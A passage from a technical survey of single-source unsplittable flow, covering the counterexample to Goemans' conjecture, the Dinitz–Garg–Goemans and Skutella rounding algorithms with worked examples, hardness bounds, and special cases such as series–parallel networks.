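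All demands in this construction are equal, and Goemans' conjecture holds in that case, so the construction is not itself a counterexample. To see whether a variant could violate the conjecture, Afrasyab studied rings of 2k + 1 options in which neighbours conflict, so at most k options can use their cheap paths together. Afrasyab then gave the options slightly smaller demands than the auxiliary terminals and obtained a fractional flow whose cheap shares total slightly more than k.

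At an allowance of d_max, however, some auxiliary demands can travel at zero cost along the first part of an option's chain. This route crosses an arc that carries t units under x, where t lies between a quarter and a half of d_max. An auxiliary demand equals d_max, so it fits on that arc once the allowance reaches d_max − t. A routing can then send every option's demand along its expensive direct arc and still cost less than x, because serving the auxiliary terminals has a cost under x but none under the new routing.

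A ring therefore forces a violation of exactly d_max − t. Within this symmetric family, the violation can come arbitrarily close to 3/4 of d_max for three options, 2/3 for five and 5/8 for seven, and it tends to 1/2 for long rings. For one ring of five, Afrasyab checked all 59,049 routings and found a threshold of 79/120, or about 0.66. Goemans' conjecture allows a violation of d_max, so these rings do not provide a new counterexample. Afrasyab notes that other constructions could force a larger violation.

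### No known upper bound

An upper bound is easy to prove if the constant may depend on the number of terminals, k. Sending every demand along its cheapest path never costs more than x, and no arc can carry more than k·d_max. It is much harder to find one constant that works for any number of terminals. In October 2025, nine months before the counterexample, Swamy and colleagues called this question "wide open" and wrote that even a proof for any constant would be a breakthrough.

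Skutella's (3, 1) guarantee limits the load on each arc to three times its capacity, so it doesn't limit the excess to a fixed multiple of d_max. On an arc with a capacity of 100·d_max, it would permit an excess of 200·d_max. For planar acyclic networks, an excess of 2·d_max is known to suffice. Rybin's network is planar and acyclic, so the best constant for that class lies between 9/8 and 2.

For general networks, Swamy and colleagues derived an allowance of 2·d_max from the Morell–Skutella conjecture, which bounds loads from above and below. In August 2026, *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (Bérczi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disproved the conjecture, so the allowance can no longer be derived this way. In the paper's main family of examples, every unsplittable flow deviates from x on some arc by an amount that approaches 9/8 of d_max. Rybin's network gives the same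 figure, but the new result does not bound the violation constant, because its problem has no costs and counts deviations below x as well as above it. Neither Bérczi and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues report an upper bound for general networks.

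## What the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans algorithm still guarantees

Rybin's counterexample leaves the 1999 theorem intact because the theorem's proof doesn't involve costs. The proof is an algorithm that moves each terminal backwards along the arcs from its own vertex to the source. The reverse of this route becomes the terminal's path.

### Moving terminals back to the source

Dinitz and colleagues begin by removing flow around directed cycles and deleting empty arcs, which makes the network acyclic. Then, if an arc (v,t) carries at least the whole demand d_t of terminal t, they move the terminal to v and reduce the flow on the arc by d_t. They delete the arc if it has no flow left, and repeat this step until no terminal can move.

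In the delivery example, each street carries its shop's whole order, so all three shops move to the junction. The two roads from the depot carry 5 tonnes each. The 4-tonne shop can move back along the valley road, which leaves 1 tonne there, and one of the 3-tonne shops can move back along the mountain road, which leaves 2. The other 3-tonne shop cannot move back, because neither road has 3 tonnes left.

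A terminal stuck in this way has at least two arcs entering its vertex, since each arc carries less than the terminal's demand. The algorithm can therefore move flow from one arc to another. Shifting 1 tonne from the valley road to the mountain road empties the valley road and brings the mountain road to 3 tonnes, so the last shop can then leave along the mountain road.

In a larger network, the shift has to run around a whole cycle so that inflow and outflow stay in balance at every vertex. Only some arcs may gain flow. Dinitz and colleagues call an arc singular if its end vertex, and every vertex reachable from there, has at most one outgoing arc. Once flow has crossed a singular arc, it has no further choice of route. Each iteration has five steps:

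1. Start at any vertex and follow arcs forward until no outgoing arc is left. This must happen because the network is acyclic, and the last vertex must hold a terminal because flow arrives there and does not leave.
2. Go backwards from that vertex along a different incoming arc, and continue backwards along singular arcs until a vertex has another outgoing arc.
3. Go forward again from there, and keep alternating until the walk returns to a vertex it has already visited. This closes a cycle.
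4. Subtract the same amount from every forward arc on the cycle and add it to every backward arc. Stop as soon as a forward arc is empty or a backward arc carries exactly the demand of a terminal waiting at its end.
5. Move terminals back where possible. A terminal may cross a singular arc only if the arc carries exactly its demand. It may cross any other arc that carries at least its demand, but singular arcs take priority.

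Every iteration removes at least one arc, because either the flow on a forward arc drops to zero or a terminal moves across a singular arc, which removes all the flow on that arc. The algorithm therefore needs at most m iterations on a network with m arcs.

The algorithm can also always find a cycle while any terminal remains unrouted. The rule for singular arcs can keep a terminal at its vertex even when an incoming arc carries more flow than the terminal demands. Dinitz and colleagues prove that such a terminal always shares its vertex with another terminal whose demand exceeds the flow on every incoming arc. The vertex therefore still has at least two incoming arcs, so step 2 works. With n vertices, m arcs and k terminals, the running time is O(nm + km).

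### Why the excess stays below one demand

Shifts add flow only to singular arcs, so an arc's flow can only fall until the arc becomes singular. The demands of the terminals that cross it before then therefore total at most x(a). Once singular, an arc stays singular, and the first terminal to cross it uses all its remaining flow and removes the arc, so at most one more demand is added. If the earlier demands had used all of x(a), the arc would already have been removed, so the final load is strictly less than x(a) + d_max.

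The argument proves the slightly stronger result that if we leave out one of the demands on an arc, the others add up to less than x(a). The excess on an arc is therefore smaller than the largest demand on it, which may be far below d_max. And if x(a) is no larger than the smallest demand, at most one terminal uses the arc. In Rybin's instance, (v,w) carries 9 units and the smallest demand is 10, so the algorithm never sends both t₂ and t₃ along their cheap paths.

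Dinitz and colleagues also report a stronger result by Leonid Zosin. Even if we raise the demand of any one terminal we choose to d_max, without changing x, some unsplittable flow still stays below x + d_max on every arc.

### A run on Rybin's instance

No terminal in Rybin's instance can move at the start, because both arcs entering each terminal carry less than its demand. Only the six arcs that end at terminals are singular, since u, v and w each have two outgoing arcs. One possible run takes three iterations:

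| Iteration | Arcs that lose flow | Arcs that gain flow | Units shifted | Result | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (s,u), (u,v), (v,t₁) | (s,t₁) | 5 | t₁ takes its expensive path | 68 |
| 2 | (s,u), (u,v), (v,w), (w,t₂) | (s,t₂) | 4 | t₂ takes its expensive path | 80 |
| 3 | (u,t₃) | (u,v), (v,w), (w,t₃) | 10 | t₃ takes its cheap path | 60 |

The first shift raises the flow on (s,t₁) from 10 to 15, which is t₁'s whole demand, and empties (v,t₁). The second does the same for t₂. Only t₃'s flow is still split, with 10 units on its expensive path and 5 on its cheap one. Since v and w now have only one outgoing arc each, (u,v) and (v,w) have become singular and may gain flow.

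In the third iteration the algorithm can shift flow in either direction, depending on which arc it follows out of u, and it has no rule for choosing between them. In the run shown, t₃ ends up on its cheap path and the final cost is 60, the lowest of any permitted routing. If the algorithm shifts flow in the other direction, t₃ ends up on its expensive path and the cost is 90.

### Where the cost rises

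The algorithm must raise the cost in its first iteration. The network has seven cycles if we ignore arc directions. On six of them, flow can shift in one direction so that only singular arcs gain flow. These six shifts raise the cost by 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 per unit of flow. One that raises it by 1 moves flow from (s,u), (u,t₃) and (w,t₂) to (w,t₃) and (s,t₂), which saves 2 on (u,t₃) and adds 3 on (s,t₂).

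Reversing any of these moves would lower the cost, but it would add flow to a trunk arc that is not yet singular, and the load bound depends on such arcs never gaining flow. Suppose we shift 10 units onto t₁'s cheap path anyway, move t₁ back along it, and then do the same for t₃. Arc (u,v) gains 10 units each time and ends up carrying both demands, which total 30 units and exceed the limit of 29.

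Debgupta, Morell and Skutella (2026), in *Unsplittable Transshipments*, credit Rohwedder and Svensson with observing that the algorithm can be adapted to keep every load above x(a) − d_max. The adapted version always shifts flow in the opposite direction, adding it to the forward arcs and taking it from the backward ones. The original version instead limits how far loads can rise. Choosing the cheaper direction each time would mix the two versions, and neither proof would then apply.

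On other networks the extra cost can be much larger. In Skutella's instance, where the cost rises from 2ε to at least 1, four of the six terminals can move back immediately. For the other two, the algorithm has only two cycles to choose from. Whichever cycle it chooses first, the algorithm shifts flow onto an arc of cost 1 and then routes a terminal over that arc.

### Congestion

Dinitz and colleagues derive several approximation results from the load bound and its per-arc version. The disproof does not affect these results, because none of them involves costs.

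Most of these results assume that the largest demand, d_max, is at most the smallest capacity, u_min. This is called the no-bottleneck assumption or the balance condition. Under this assumption, if a fractional flow fits within the capacities, the algorithm produces a load on each arc a below u(a) + d_max, which is at most 2u(a). The congestion, which is the largest ratio of load to capacity, is therefore less than 2.

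If no fractional flow fits within the capacities, we can compute the smallest factor α by which we must multiply them all for one to fit. No unsplittable flow can have congestion below α. The algorithm keeps each load below α·u(a) + d_max ≤ 2α·u(a), so its congestion is at most twice the lowest possible, which makes it a 2-approximation.

A family of instances shows that 2 is the best possible bound relative to a fractional flow. For a whole number q ≥ 2, the source has arcs to q vertices, each of which holds a terminal with demand 1 − 1/q. Each vertex also has an arc to a last terminal with demand 1, and all capacities are 1. A fractional flow can meet every demand by sending 1/q to the last terminal through each vertex, which exactly fills the arcs out of the source. An unsplittable flow has to send the whole unit through one vertex, which puts a load of 2 − 1/q on the arc from the source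 to that vertex. This load is 1.75 for q = 4 and approaches 2 as q grows.

Every unsplittable flow on this family has that congestion, so the example does not rule out a better approximation relative to the best unsplittable flow. Skutella notes that earlier work on scheduling rules out any polynomial-time algorithm with a factor below 3/2 unless P = NP. The best possible factor therefore lies between 3/2 and 2.

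Without the no-bottleneck assumption, Dinitz and colleagues obtain a factor of 5. They start from a fractional flow that sends each demand only over arcs with at least that much capacity, and that loads each arc to at most α times its capacity, where α is at least 1. They sort the demands into groups so that the largest possible demand halves from one group to the next, and round each group separately. On an arc of capacity u, the groups that may use it have upper limits of at most 2u, u, u/2 and so on, so rounding adds at most 4u to the load. The total is then at most αu + 4u, which is at most 5αu. For this version, Skutella proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor below (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, unless P = NP.

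The same bounds hold for undirected networks. One replaces each edge by two opposite arcs and cancels any flow that runs both ways.

### Rounds and throughput

A planner who cannot exceed the capacities can serve the terminals in several rounds, each with the full capacities available. Under the no-bottleneck assumption, five rounds are always enough if a fractional flow fits within the capacities.

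The proof treats demands up to u_min/2 separately from larger ones. For the smaller demands, it makes two copies of the network, gives each arc half its capacity in each copy, and connects both copies to a common source and common terminals. The algorithm exceeds an arc's halved capacity by less than u_min/2, so the flow in each copy fits within the original capacities and forms one round.

The larger demands need three copies, each with a third of the capacity. Let d be the largest demand. If an arc's capacity u is at least 3d/2, its load in each copy is below u/3 + d, which is at most u. If u is smaller, the arc's capacity in each copy is below d/2, and each of these demands is at least d/2. By the per-arc statement, at most one terminal then uses the arc in each copy, and its demand fits because no demand exceeds any capacity.

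Some instances need three rounds, but it is not known whether three, four or five are needed in general. Dinitz and colleagues show that four rounds are enough if all capacities are whole numbers and no demand exceeds 1. If every demand is also a power of 1/2 (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), three are enough.

With only one round, the aim is to serve as much demand as possible. Since five rounds serve all the demand, one of them must carry at least a fifth of it. Dinitz and colleagues raise this to 22.6 percent by combining two methods, both of which take u_min = 1 and use a threshold β. The first discards demands above β and uses copies of the network to route a fraction 1 − β of the rest. The second treats every demand up to β as exactly β and rounds capacities down to multiples of β. These demands are then equal, so an ordinary maximum-flow computation gives each demand it serves a single path.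 The second method works well for demands close to β but badly for much smaller ones.

The algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the best result. The total demand is always less than 4.43 times the amount served. Dinitz and colleagues also constructed instances where a fractional flow serves all the demand, but no unsplittable flow within the capacities can serve more than 38.45 percent of it.

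The factor of 4.43 also holds when even a fractional flow cannot meet every demand. The proof uses a variant of the main theorem. If a flow delivers only part of each demand, F units in total, then an unsplittable flow exists that fully serves a subset of the terminals, delivers at least F units, and satisfies the same per-arc bound.

### Earlier constants and later work

Kleinberg's *Single-source unsplittable flow* gave the first constant factors for all three problems in 1996. Μηλολιδάκης (2021) writes in *Μία επισκόπηση των μονοαφετηριακών αδιαίρετων ροών* that Kleinberg cared more about an elegant proof that such constants exist than about making them small, and stated an exact value only for congestion. Kolliopoulos and Stein improved the constants in 1997, two years before the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans paper.

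| Problem | Kleinberg, 1996 | Kolliopoulos and Stein, 1997 | Dinitz and colleagues, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, d_max ≤ u_min | 16 (8.25 if undirected) | 3.23 | 2 |
| Congestion, arbitrary capacities | none | 5.83 | 5 |
| Number of rounds, d_max ≤ u_min | constant, not stated | 13 | 5 |
| Share of the maximum routable demand, d_max ≤ u_min | constant, not stated | 0.075 | 0.226 |

The 1999 constants for the no-bottleneck case still appear to be the best known. *The Inapproximability of Maximum Single-Sink Unsplittable, Priority and Confluent Flow Problems* (2015) gives 4.43 as the best factor for throughput, and Debgupta and colleagues (February 2026) cite no improvement on any of the three constants. *Pinning on Tight Cuts* (June 2026) still described the 1999 theorem as the most prominent single-source result of its kind. Morell and Skutella, in *Single source unsplittable flows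 with arc-wise lower and upper bounds* (2021), gave a proof that Μηλολιδάκης considers much simpler, but the bound remains d_max.

The no-bottleneck assumption matters most for throughput, where the goal is to serve as many terminals as possible. The 2015 paper cites a theorem by Azar and Regev for directed networks with arbitrary capacities. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of O(m^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0, which also rules out a constant factor.

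### Several sources

Debgupta and colleagues extended the theorem to networks with several sources, each with a fixed supply. In an unsplittable transshipment, a terminal may receive goods from more than one source, but each source can use only one path to it. The algorithm therefore has to choose how much each source sends to each terminal and along which path. For every fractional transshipment x on an acyclic network, it finds an unsplittable one whose load on every arc a is strictly less than x(a) + d_max.

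The modified algorithm looks for cycles that avoid the artificial source, a node added with an arc to each real source. The 1999 algorithm, run unchanged on this network, could shift flow around a cycle through the artificial source, which would change how much each real source supplies.

Sometimes no such cycle exists. Suppose the forward walk arrives at a vertex w along an arc a′, and every backward route from w along the other arcs leads to the artificial source. Without that source, these routes form a tree whose arcs all point towards w. The algorithm picks a terminal at w whose demand exceeds the flow on a′ and splits the demand in two. One part equals the flow on a′ and moves back along that arc. The tree has exactly enough flow for the other part and all remaining demands at its vertices, so the algorithm routes these through the tree, then deletes the tree and a′.

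With p sources and k terminals, splitting demands this way uses at most p + k − 1 paths. Running the algorithm with all arcs reversed bounds the excess by the largest supply instead of the largest demand, so a planner can choose the smaller bound. If no demand exceeds any capacity, the algorithm is again a 2-approximation for congestion.

The results on rounds carry over only in part, because goods that a source sends in one round are no longer available in the next. Debgupta and colleagues prove that six rounds are enough if d_max is at most u_min/3, and four if it is at most u_min/4. Whenever d_max is smaller than u_min, they prove a bound that depends only on the gap between the two. The case d_max = u_min remains open. The throughput guarantee of 22.6 percent still holds if no demand exceeds any source's supply. If d_max is at most half the average supply, they guarantee one fourteenth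 of the total demand.

None of these proofs relies on Goemans' conjecture. Debgupta and colleagues mention costs only as a subject for future work. A cost-preserving version with an allowance of d_max is now known to be impossible, because single-source networks are a special case. They also conjectured that some unsplittable transshipment stays within d_max of x on every arc, both above and below. The Morell–Skutella conjecture is the single-source case of this, so the counterexample that Bérczi and colleagues published six months later disproves the more general conjecture too.

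## Approximation algorithms for minimum-cost unsplittable flow

The 1999 algorithm is little use to a carrier with a fixed budget, because the routing it returns can cost far more than the split routing. Skutella's algorithm, first published in 2000, never exceeds the budget. Its (3, 1) guarantee allows loads of up to three times capacity, compared with the two times that Goemans' conjecture would have allowed, but its proof doesn't depend on the conjecture. Unless stated otherwise, the results below assume that no demand exceeds any capacity (d_max ≤ u_min).

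### From (3, 2) to (3, 1)

Kleinberg's first guarantee with costs was roughly (10.5, 7.5) for undirected networks. Kolliopoulos and Stein improved this to (3, 2) in *Approximation Algorithms for Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2002). Their method can also reduce the cost factor to 1 + ε, but the congestion factor then grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the cost factor never reaches exactly 1.

Skutella traces the extra cost to a rounding step. Unsplittable routing is much easier when every demand is a power of two times some unit, so Kolliopoulos and Stein round each demand up to such a value. A demand slightly above 4 becomes 8, and the flow has to grow to match, which can double its cost. Skutella instead rounds demands down and removes the surplus flow from the most expensive paths.

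The algorithm starts from a fractional flow x on an acyclic network and has three steps:

1. Shrink the demands. Round each demand down to the nearest value among d_min, 2d_min, 4d_min and so on, where d_min is the smallest demand. For each terminal in turn, remove the surplus from the most expensive path to it that still carries flow.
2. Route the shrunken demands, smallest first. Round the load on every arc up to a multiple of the smallest remaining demand, and treat the result as the arc's capacity. Compute a minimum-cost flow in multiples of that demand. Give each terminal with that demand a path along arcs that carry flow, and subtract its demand there. Repeat with the next larger demand until every terminal has a path.
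3. Restore the demands. Send each terminal's original demand along the path it received.

Suppose the three shops in the delivery example order 7, 3 and 2 tonnes. The split routing sends 5 tonnes through the valley at 1 euro per tonne and 7 tonnes over the mountain at 3 euros per tonne.

| Stage | Valley road (tonnes) | Mountain road (tonnes) | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split routing x | 5 | 7 | 26 |
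| Orders shrunk to 4, 2 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Flow in multiples of 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Flow in multiples of 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Original orders restored | 12 | 0 | 12 |

After the third row, the algorithm can choose roads for the two small orders. If it sends both through the valley, the largest order is still split, with 2 tonnes on each road. Rounding both loads up to 4 makes room for the whole order in the valley, where it is cheaper.

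On Rybin's instance, all three demands become 10. This removes 5 units from each of (s,t₁) and (u,t₃) and lowers the cost from 58 to 38. The trunk arcs (s,u), (u,v) and (v,w) now carry 19, 14 and 9 units, which round up to limits of 20, 20 and 10. The only routing that fits these limits and costs at most 38 sends t₁ and t₃ along their low-cost paths and t₂ along its high-cost path. With the original demands restored, this routing costs 30 and puts 30 units on (u,v), one more than Goemans' conjecture allowed.

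### Why the cost holds and the load at most triples

Restoring the demands adds flow, so it could push the cost above that of x. The choice of paths in the first step prevents this. Write x̄ for the flow after shrinking, d̄_i for the shrunken demands and c(P_i) for the cost per unit of terminal t_i's final path. The second step never raises the cost, because the current flow always fits within the rounded-up capacities and the algorithm replaces it with a cheapest one. Hence

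Σ d̄_i·c(P_i) ≤ cost of x̄.

The path P_i uses only arcs that still carry flow in x̄, so it was available throughout the first step. Every path that lost flow for t_i was therefore at least as expensive as P_i, and

Σ (d_i − d̄_i)·c(P_i) ≤ cost of x − cost of x̄.

Adding the two lines shows that the final routing costs no more than x.

For the load, first consider the shrunken demands. Rounding up to multiples of the smallest one, δ₁, adds less than δ₁ to an arc. When the algorithm moves on to the next demand, δ₂, the remaining load is already a multiple of δ₁, so rounding adds at most δ₂ − δ₁. These increases add up to less than the largest shrunken demand that uses the arc. If we leave that demand out, the other shrunken demands on the arc therefore total less than x̄(a). (When the original demands already divide one another, the shrinking step is unnecessary and the conjecture holds.)

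Each original demand is less than twice its shrunken value. With the largest demand left out, the original demands on the arc total less than 2x(a), and the largest adds at most d_max:

y(a) < 2x(a) + d_max.

If x fits within the capacities, the right-hand side is at most 2u(a) + d_max ≤ 3u(a), which gives (3, 1). If no fractional flow within the budget fits, Skutella first scales up the capacities, as in the proof without costs. The congestion is then less than three times the lowest possible for that budget.

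### Smaller errors on busy arcs

On an arc that carries 100·d_max, this bound allows an excess of 101·d_max. Skutella reduces the factor of 2 by rounding demands down to powers of √2. The rounded demands fall into two groups, each consisting of powers of two times a common unit, and the algorithm routes the groups separately. Each demand shrinks by a factor of at most √2, but each group can add one extra demand to an arc. The load stays below √2·x(a) + (1 + 1/√2)·d_max, which reduces the allowed excess on the same arc to about 43·d_max.

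The same proof works for r groups, with demands rounded to powers of 2^(1/r), though Skutella's paper doesn't state this general version. The load is then at most

2^(1/r)·x(a) + d_max/(2 − 2·2^(−1/r)).

With ten groups, the excess on an arc with flow x(a) = 100·d_max is below 15·d_max. If the busiest arc carries M·d_max, a suitable number of groups r keeps the excess on every arc to about √(2M)·d_max.

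With k terminals, M is at most k, so some cost-preserving routing has an excess of at most roughly √(2k)·d_max. When there are many terminals, this is much better than the k·d_max bound from sending every demand along its cheapest path, but it still grows with k, so it doesn't give a constant bound on the excess for general networks.

### Small capacities and several rounds

When some demands exceed some capacities, Skutella proves a guarantee of (3 + 2√2, 1), or about (5.83, 1). As in the factor-5 proof by Dinitz and colleagues, each demand uses only arcs with at least that much capacity, and the algorithm routes groups of similar demands separately. Demands within a group differ by at most a factor β, and the algorithm rounds them down to the same value. Restoring the original demands multiplies the load by at most β. Each group can also add one demand to an arc. The largest demand that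 can use an arc of capacity u belongs to a group whose upper limit is at most βu, and the limits shrink by a factor β from one group to the next, so these additions total at most β²u/(β − 1). The load on an arc is therefore at most β + β²/(β − 1) times its capacity. This bound is smallest at β = 1 + 1/√2, where it equals 3 + 2√2.

In *New algorithms for the minimum-cost single-source unsplittable flow problem*, Peng, Tan and Yang cite this as the best ratio for the general problem before their work, and call (2, 1) an outstanding open question.

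Skutella also shows that if x fits within the capacities, eight rounds are enough to serve all terminals without exceeding any capacity, and together they cost no more than x. The proof copies the network, as in the five-round result without costs, but uses four copies each for demands up to u_min/2 and for larger ones, instead of two and three. It needs more copies because Skutella's load bound contains 2x(a) instead of x(a). One of the eight rounds serves at least an eighth of the total demand.

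Respecting the budget makes every constant worse:

| Problem | Dinitz and colleagues, costs ignored | Skutella, cost-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion, d_max ≤ u_min | 2 | 3 |
| Congestion, arbitrary capacities | 5 | 5.83 |
| Rounds, if x fits within the capacities | 5 | 8 |
| Share of demand served in one round, if x fits | 0.226 | 0.125 |

### No factor below 2

Erlebach and Hall (2001) proved in *NP-hardness of broadcast scheduling and inapproximability of single-source unsplittable min-cost flow* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves (2 − ε, 1) for any ε > 0. This holds even if no demand exceeds any capacity. Without a budget, the corresponding lower bound is 3/2.

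Erlebach and Hall's proof starts from a scheduling problem in which a server can broadcast one of n messages at each time step. Clients request messages at known times, and the aim is to minimize their total waiting time. Erlebach and Hall first show that the problem is NP-hard, then translate it into a flow problem with all capacities equal to 1.

Each message has a row of vertices, one for every time step. An arc from one time to a later one in the same row means that the server broadcasts the message at both times but not in between. The arc's cost is the total waiting time of the requests for that message that arrive between those times. One unit of flow along each row therefore gives a broadcast schedule for that message, and the cost of the flow is the total waiting time.

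The network must also allow only one message to go out at a time. Erlebach and Hall replace each vertex by an arc of capacity 1 and add n − 1 demands of size 1 − ε′ for each time step. These demands have to cross the rows, leaving only one row free. The arcs from the source to these demands are too expensive for the timetable flows to use profitably.

Any two demands on the same arc put a load of at least 2 − 2ε′ on it. If ε′ is less than ε/2, this load is more than 2 − ε, so an algorithm with a (2 − ε, 1) guarantee cannot put two demands on one arc. The algorithm therefore finds a valid timetable whenever one exists within the budget, and a binary search over budgets finds the best one.

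Assuming P ≠ NP, the best possible congestion factor for a cost-preserving algorithm therefore lies between 2 and 3. Erlebach and Hall noted that their bound would be tight if Goemans' conjecture were true. A (2, 1) algorithm can no longer come from the conjecture, but one could still exist.

### Does the counterexample rule out (2, 1)?

If each arc's capacity equals its load under x, Rybin's instance violates the no-bottleneck assumption, because (w,t₂) has capacity 4 and d_max is 15. Testing (2, 1) therefore requires raising every capacity below 15 to 15, which leaves only (s,u) higher, at 24. Doubling the capacities gives 48 on (s,u) and 30 on every other arc. Any two terminals can then take their cheap paths together, because the loads on the three trunk arcs are at most 40, 30 and 25. All three together would put 40 units on (u,v), exceeding its capacity of 30. The cheapest routing within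 the doubled capacities costs 30.

Raising the capacities also allows a fractional flow that costs 51, down from Ge and colleagues' figure of 58. It sends 9 units of t₂'s demand and 6 of t₃'s along the cheap paths, and the rest along expensive ones. The best unsplittable flow within the undoubled capacities costs 60, because t₃'s demand is the only one that fits on (s,u). The routing that costs 30 is cheaper than both of these flows.

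Changing the demands, flow or costs on this network wouldn't help. No demand exceeds any capacity, so a doubled capacity always has room for two demands, and neither (u,v) nor (v,w) can rule out a pair of cheap paths. Only (s,u) can, because t₃ uses it whichever path it takes, and the only pair it can exclude is the one for t₁ and t₂. The doubled capacity is also at least x(a) + d_max on every arc, so any remaining conflict was already present under the conjecture's limit. There are therefore fewer than three conflicting pairs, and by the earlier averaging argument x is an average of permitted routings.

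A different network might still have a fractional flow that is cheaper than every unsplittable flow within the doubled capacities. Such a network would rule out a (2, 1) guarantee relative to the fractional optimum, which is the comparison that rounding proofs use. No capacity factor below 2 is possible in this comparison, even with unlimited computing time, because instances by Dinitz and colleagues force a load of 2 − 1/q.

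No single instance can refute (2, 1) relative to the best unsplittable routing within the capacities, because that routing itself satisfies both conditions. The only question is whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a routing that does. Ruling out (2, 1) would therefore take a hardness proof like Erlebach and Hall's, which excludes every factor below 2 but not 2 itself.

### Allowing two or more paths

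Kolliopoulos (2005) showed in *Minimum-cost single-source 2-splittable flow* that (2, 1) is achievable if each demand may use two paths. The algorithm cuts each demand into two unequal pieces, both powers of 1/2. Cutting every demand in half instead and running Skutella's algorithm gives (2.5, 1), since the largest demand is then half as big.

Suppose the smallest capacity is 1, so no demand exceeds 1. The algorithm splits a demand of 0.9 into pieces of 0.5 and 0.25, each the largest power of 1/2 that fits into what is left. It splits a demand of exactly 1 into two halves, so no piece is larger than 1/2. The pieces cover at least three quarters of each demand, and the algorithm removes the rest of the flow from the most expensive paths, as Skutella does.

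The pieces are all powers of 1/2, so the algorithm can route them without raising the cost and with an excess of less than 1/2 on any arc. It then scales each terminal's pieces up to the full demand, by a factor of at most 4/3. For the demand of 0.9 the factor is 1.2, and the two paths carry 0.6 and 0.3. The load on an arc is at most

(4/3)·(u(a) + 1/2) = (4/3)·u(a) + 2/3 ≤ 2u(a).

The cost stays within the budget for the same reason as in Skutella's proof.

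Kolliopoulos mentions that more than two paths allow better bounds but omits the details. With k pieces per demand, the same calculation gives a congestion factor of (3/2)/(1 − 2^(−k)), which is 3 for one path, 2 for two and about 1.71 for three. *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* (Salazar and Skutella, 2009), motivated by the open question about single paths, gives an approximation result for any fixed number k of paths per terminal.

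In Rybin's instance, each terminal has only two paths, so x needs no rounding if each terminal is allowed to use two.

### Guarantees that assumed the conjecture

No published algorithm is known to depend on Goemans' conjecture for its guarantee. Erlebach and Hall use the conjecture only to comment on whether their lower bound is tight, and Kolliopoulos treats (2, 1) for single paths as an open question. Swamy and colleagues' conditional result assumes the Morell–Skutella conjecture instead. The disproof therefore seems to have ruled out the expected way to obtain (2, 1) without invalidating any existing algorithm.

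## Networks and demands where the conjecture holds, and planar networks where it fails

Goemans' conjecture is true in several special cases, so a carrier can still obtain a (2, 1) guarantee if its demands or its network have enough structure. The proofs cover equal demands, demands that divide one another, deliveries through a single layer of warehouses, and series–parallel networks. The conjecture fails for planar networks, but a version with twice the allowance is true.

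### Equal demands and demands that divide one another

When all demands are equal, the conjecture holds because x is an average of whole-number flows, as described earlier. Rybin's network shows how equal demands prevent a failure. If every demand is 1, the amounts f₁, f₂ and f₃ on the cheap paths are also the shares. The conflict on (u,v) requires f₁ + f₂ + f₃ < 2 − 1 = 1, so the shares cannot total more than one whole option.

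Equal demands do not prevent the conflicts themselves, which also occur in Afrasyab's general construction, where every demand is 1.

Skutella's 2002 paper proves the conjecture when each demand is a whole multiple of every smaller one, as with 5, 10 and 40. Debgupta and colleagues credit Kolliopoulos and Stein with the same observation. For such demands, Skutella's algorithm needs no shrinking step, and rounding the loads adds less than the largest demand to any arc.

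This calculation fails for Rybin's demands of 10 and 15. When the algorithm moves from demands of 10 to demands of 15, the proof requires that it add at most 5 units to an arc, but rounding a load of 20 up to 30 adds 10.

The condition on demands from Ge and colleagues implies that the conjecture fails on Rybin's network only if the smallest demand is more than half the largest but not equal to it. If the smallest demand divides the largest, it is either equal to the largest or at most half of it, so the conjecture cannot fail on this network in either case.

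Neither condition on the demands can be relaxed much. Demands of 100, 99 and 100 allow a counterexample on Rybin's network, and so do demands of 100, 51 and 100. The violations are small, however, and by the earlier formula 3ρ − 2ρ², where ρ is the smallest demand divided by the largest, an allowance of 1.01·d_max is enough in both cases.

Morell and Skutella strengthened the result for demands that divide one another, showing that some cost-preserving unsplittable flow stays within d_max of x on every arc, above and below.

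### One layer of warehouses

Suppose a factory supplies several warehouses, which supply the customers directly. All arcs lead from the factory to a warehouse or from a warehouse to a customer. Traub and colleagues attribute this case to techniques that Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos published in 1990. A later rounding method by Shmoys and Tardos gives a short proof:

1. For each warehouse, list the customers it serves under x, from the largest demand to the smallest. Divide the list into slots so that the customers' shares in each slot add up to 1. The last slot may be only partly full, and a customer's share may extend over two slots.
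2. The shares now describe a fractional matching between customers and slots. By the integrality of flows, some whole matching costs no more. It gives each customer one slot and each slot at most one customer.
3. Send each customer's whole demand through the warehouse that owns the slot.

The customer in a warehouse's first slot adds at most d_max to the load. A customer in any later slot has a demand no larger than any in the slot before, so it is at most that slot's average, which is what the earlier slot contributes to x. The load on the arc from the factory to the warehouse is therefore at most x(a) + d_max. An arc from a warehouse to a customer carries at most one demand, so it also stays within the limit.

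For example, suppose two warehouses each serve half of each of four orders, which weigh 5, 4, 3 and 2 tonnes. This split routing sends each warehouse 7 tonnes. Each warehouse has one slot for the orders of 5 and 4 tonnes and another for those of 3 and 2. After rounding, a warehouse handles one order from each slot, for a total of 6, 7 or 8 tonnes, while the conjecture would have allowed up to 12.

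A triangle of conflicts like Rybin's cannot cause a failure here. Two customers' chosen paths can share only the arc from the factory to a warehouse. If three chosen paths conflict in pairs, all three must therefore use the same warehouse, and one arc must rule out every pair. Let F be the amount that x sends over this arc along the three paths. A conflict between customers i and j requires

F < d_i + d_j − d_max,

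and the right-hand side is at most the smaller of d_i and d_j. So F is less than each of the three demands, and the three shares total at most F divided by the smallest demand, which is less than 1. Rybin's network avoids this limit by using a different arc for each conflict.

### Series–parallel networks

A series–parallel digraph is a directed network with one start and one end, built from single arcs by repeatedly joining two networks in series or in parallel. Joining in series attaches the end of one network to the start of the other, and joining in parallel merges their starts and merges their ends. The two roads in the delivery example form a series–parallel digraph if we place all three shops at the junction.

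Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved that on these networks, every fractional flow x is an average of unsplittable flows whose loads satisfy

x(a) − d_max < y(a) < x(a) + d_max on every arc a.

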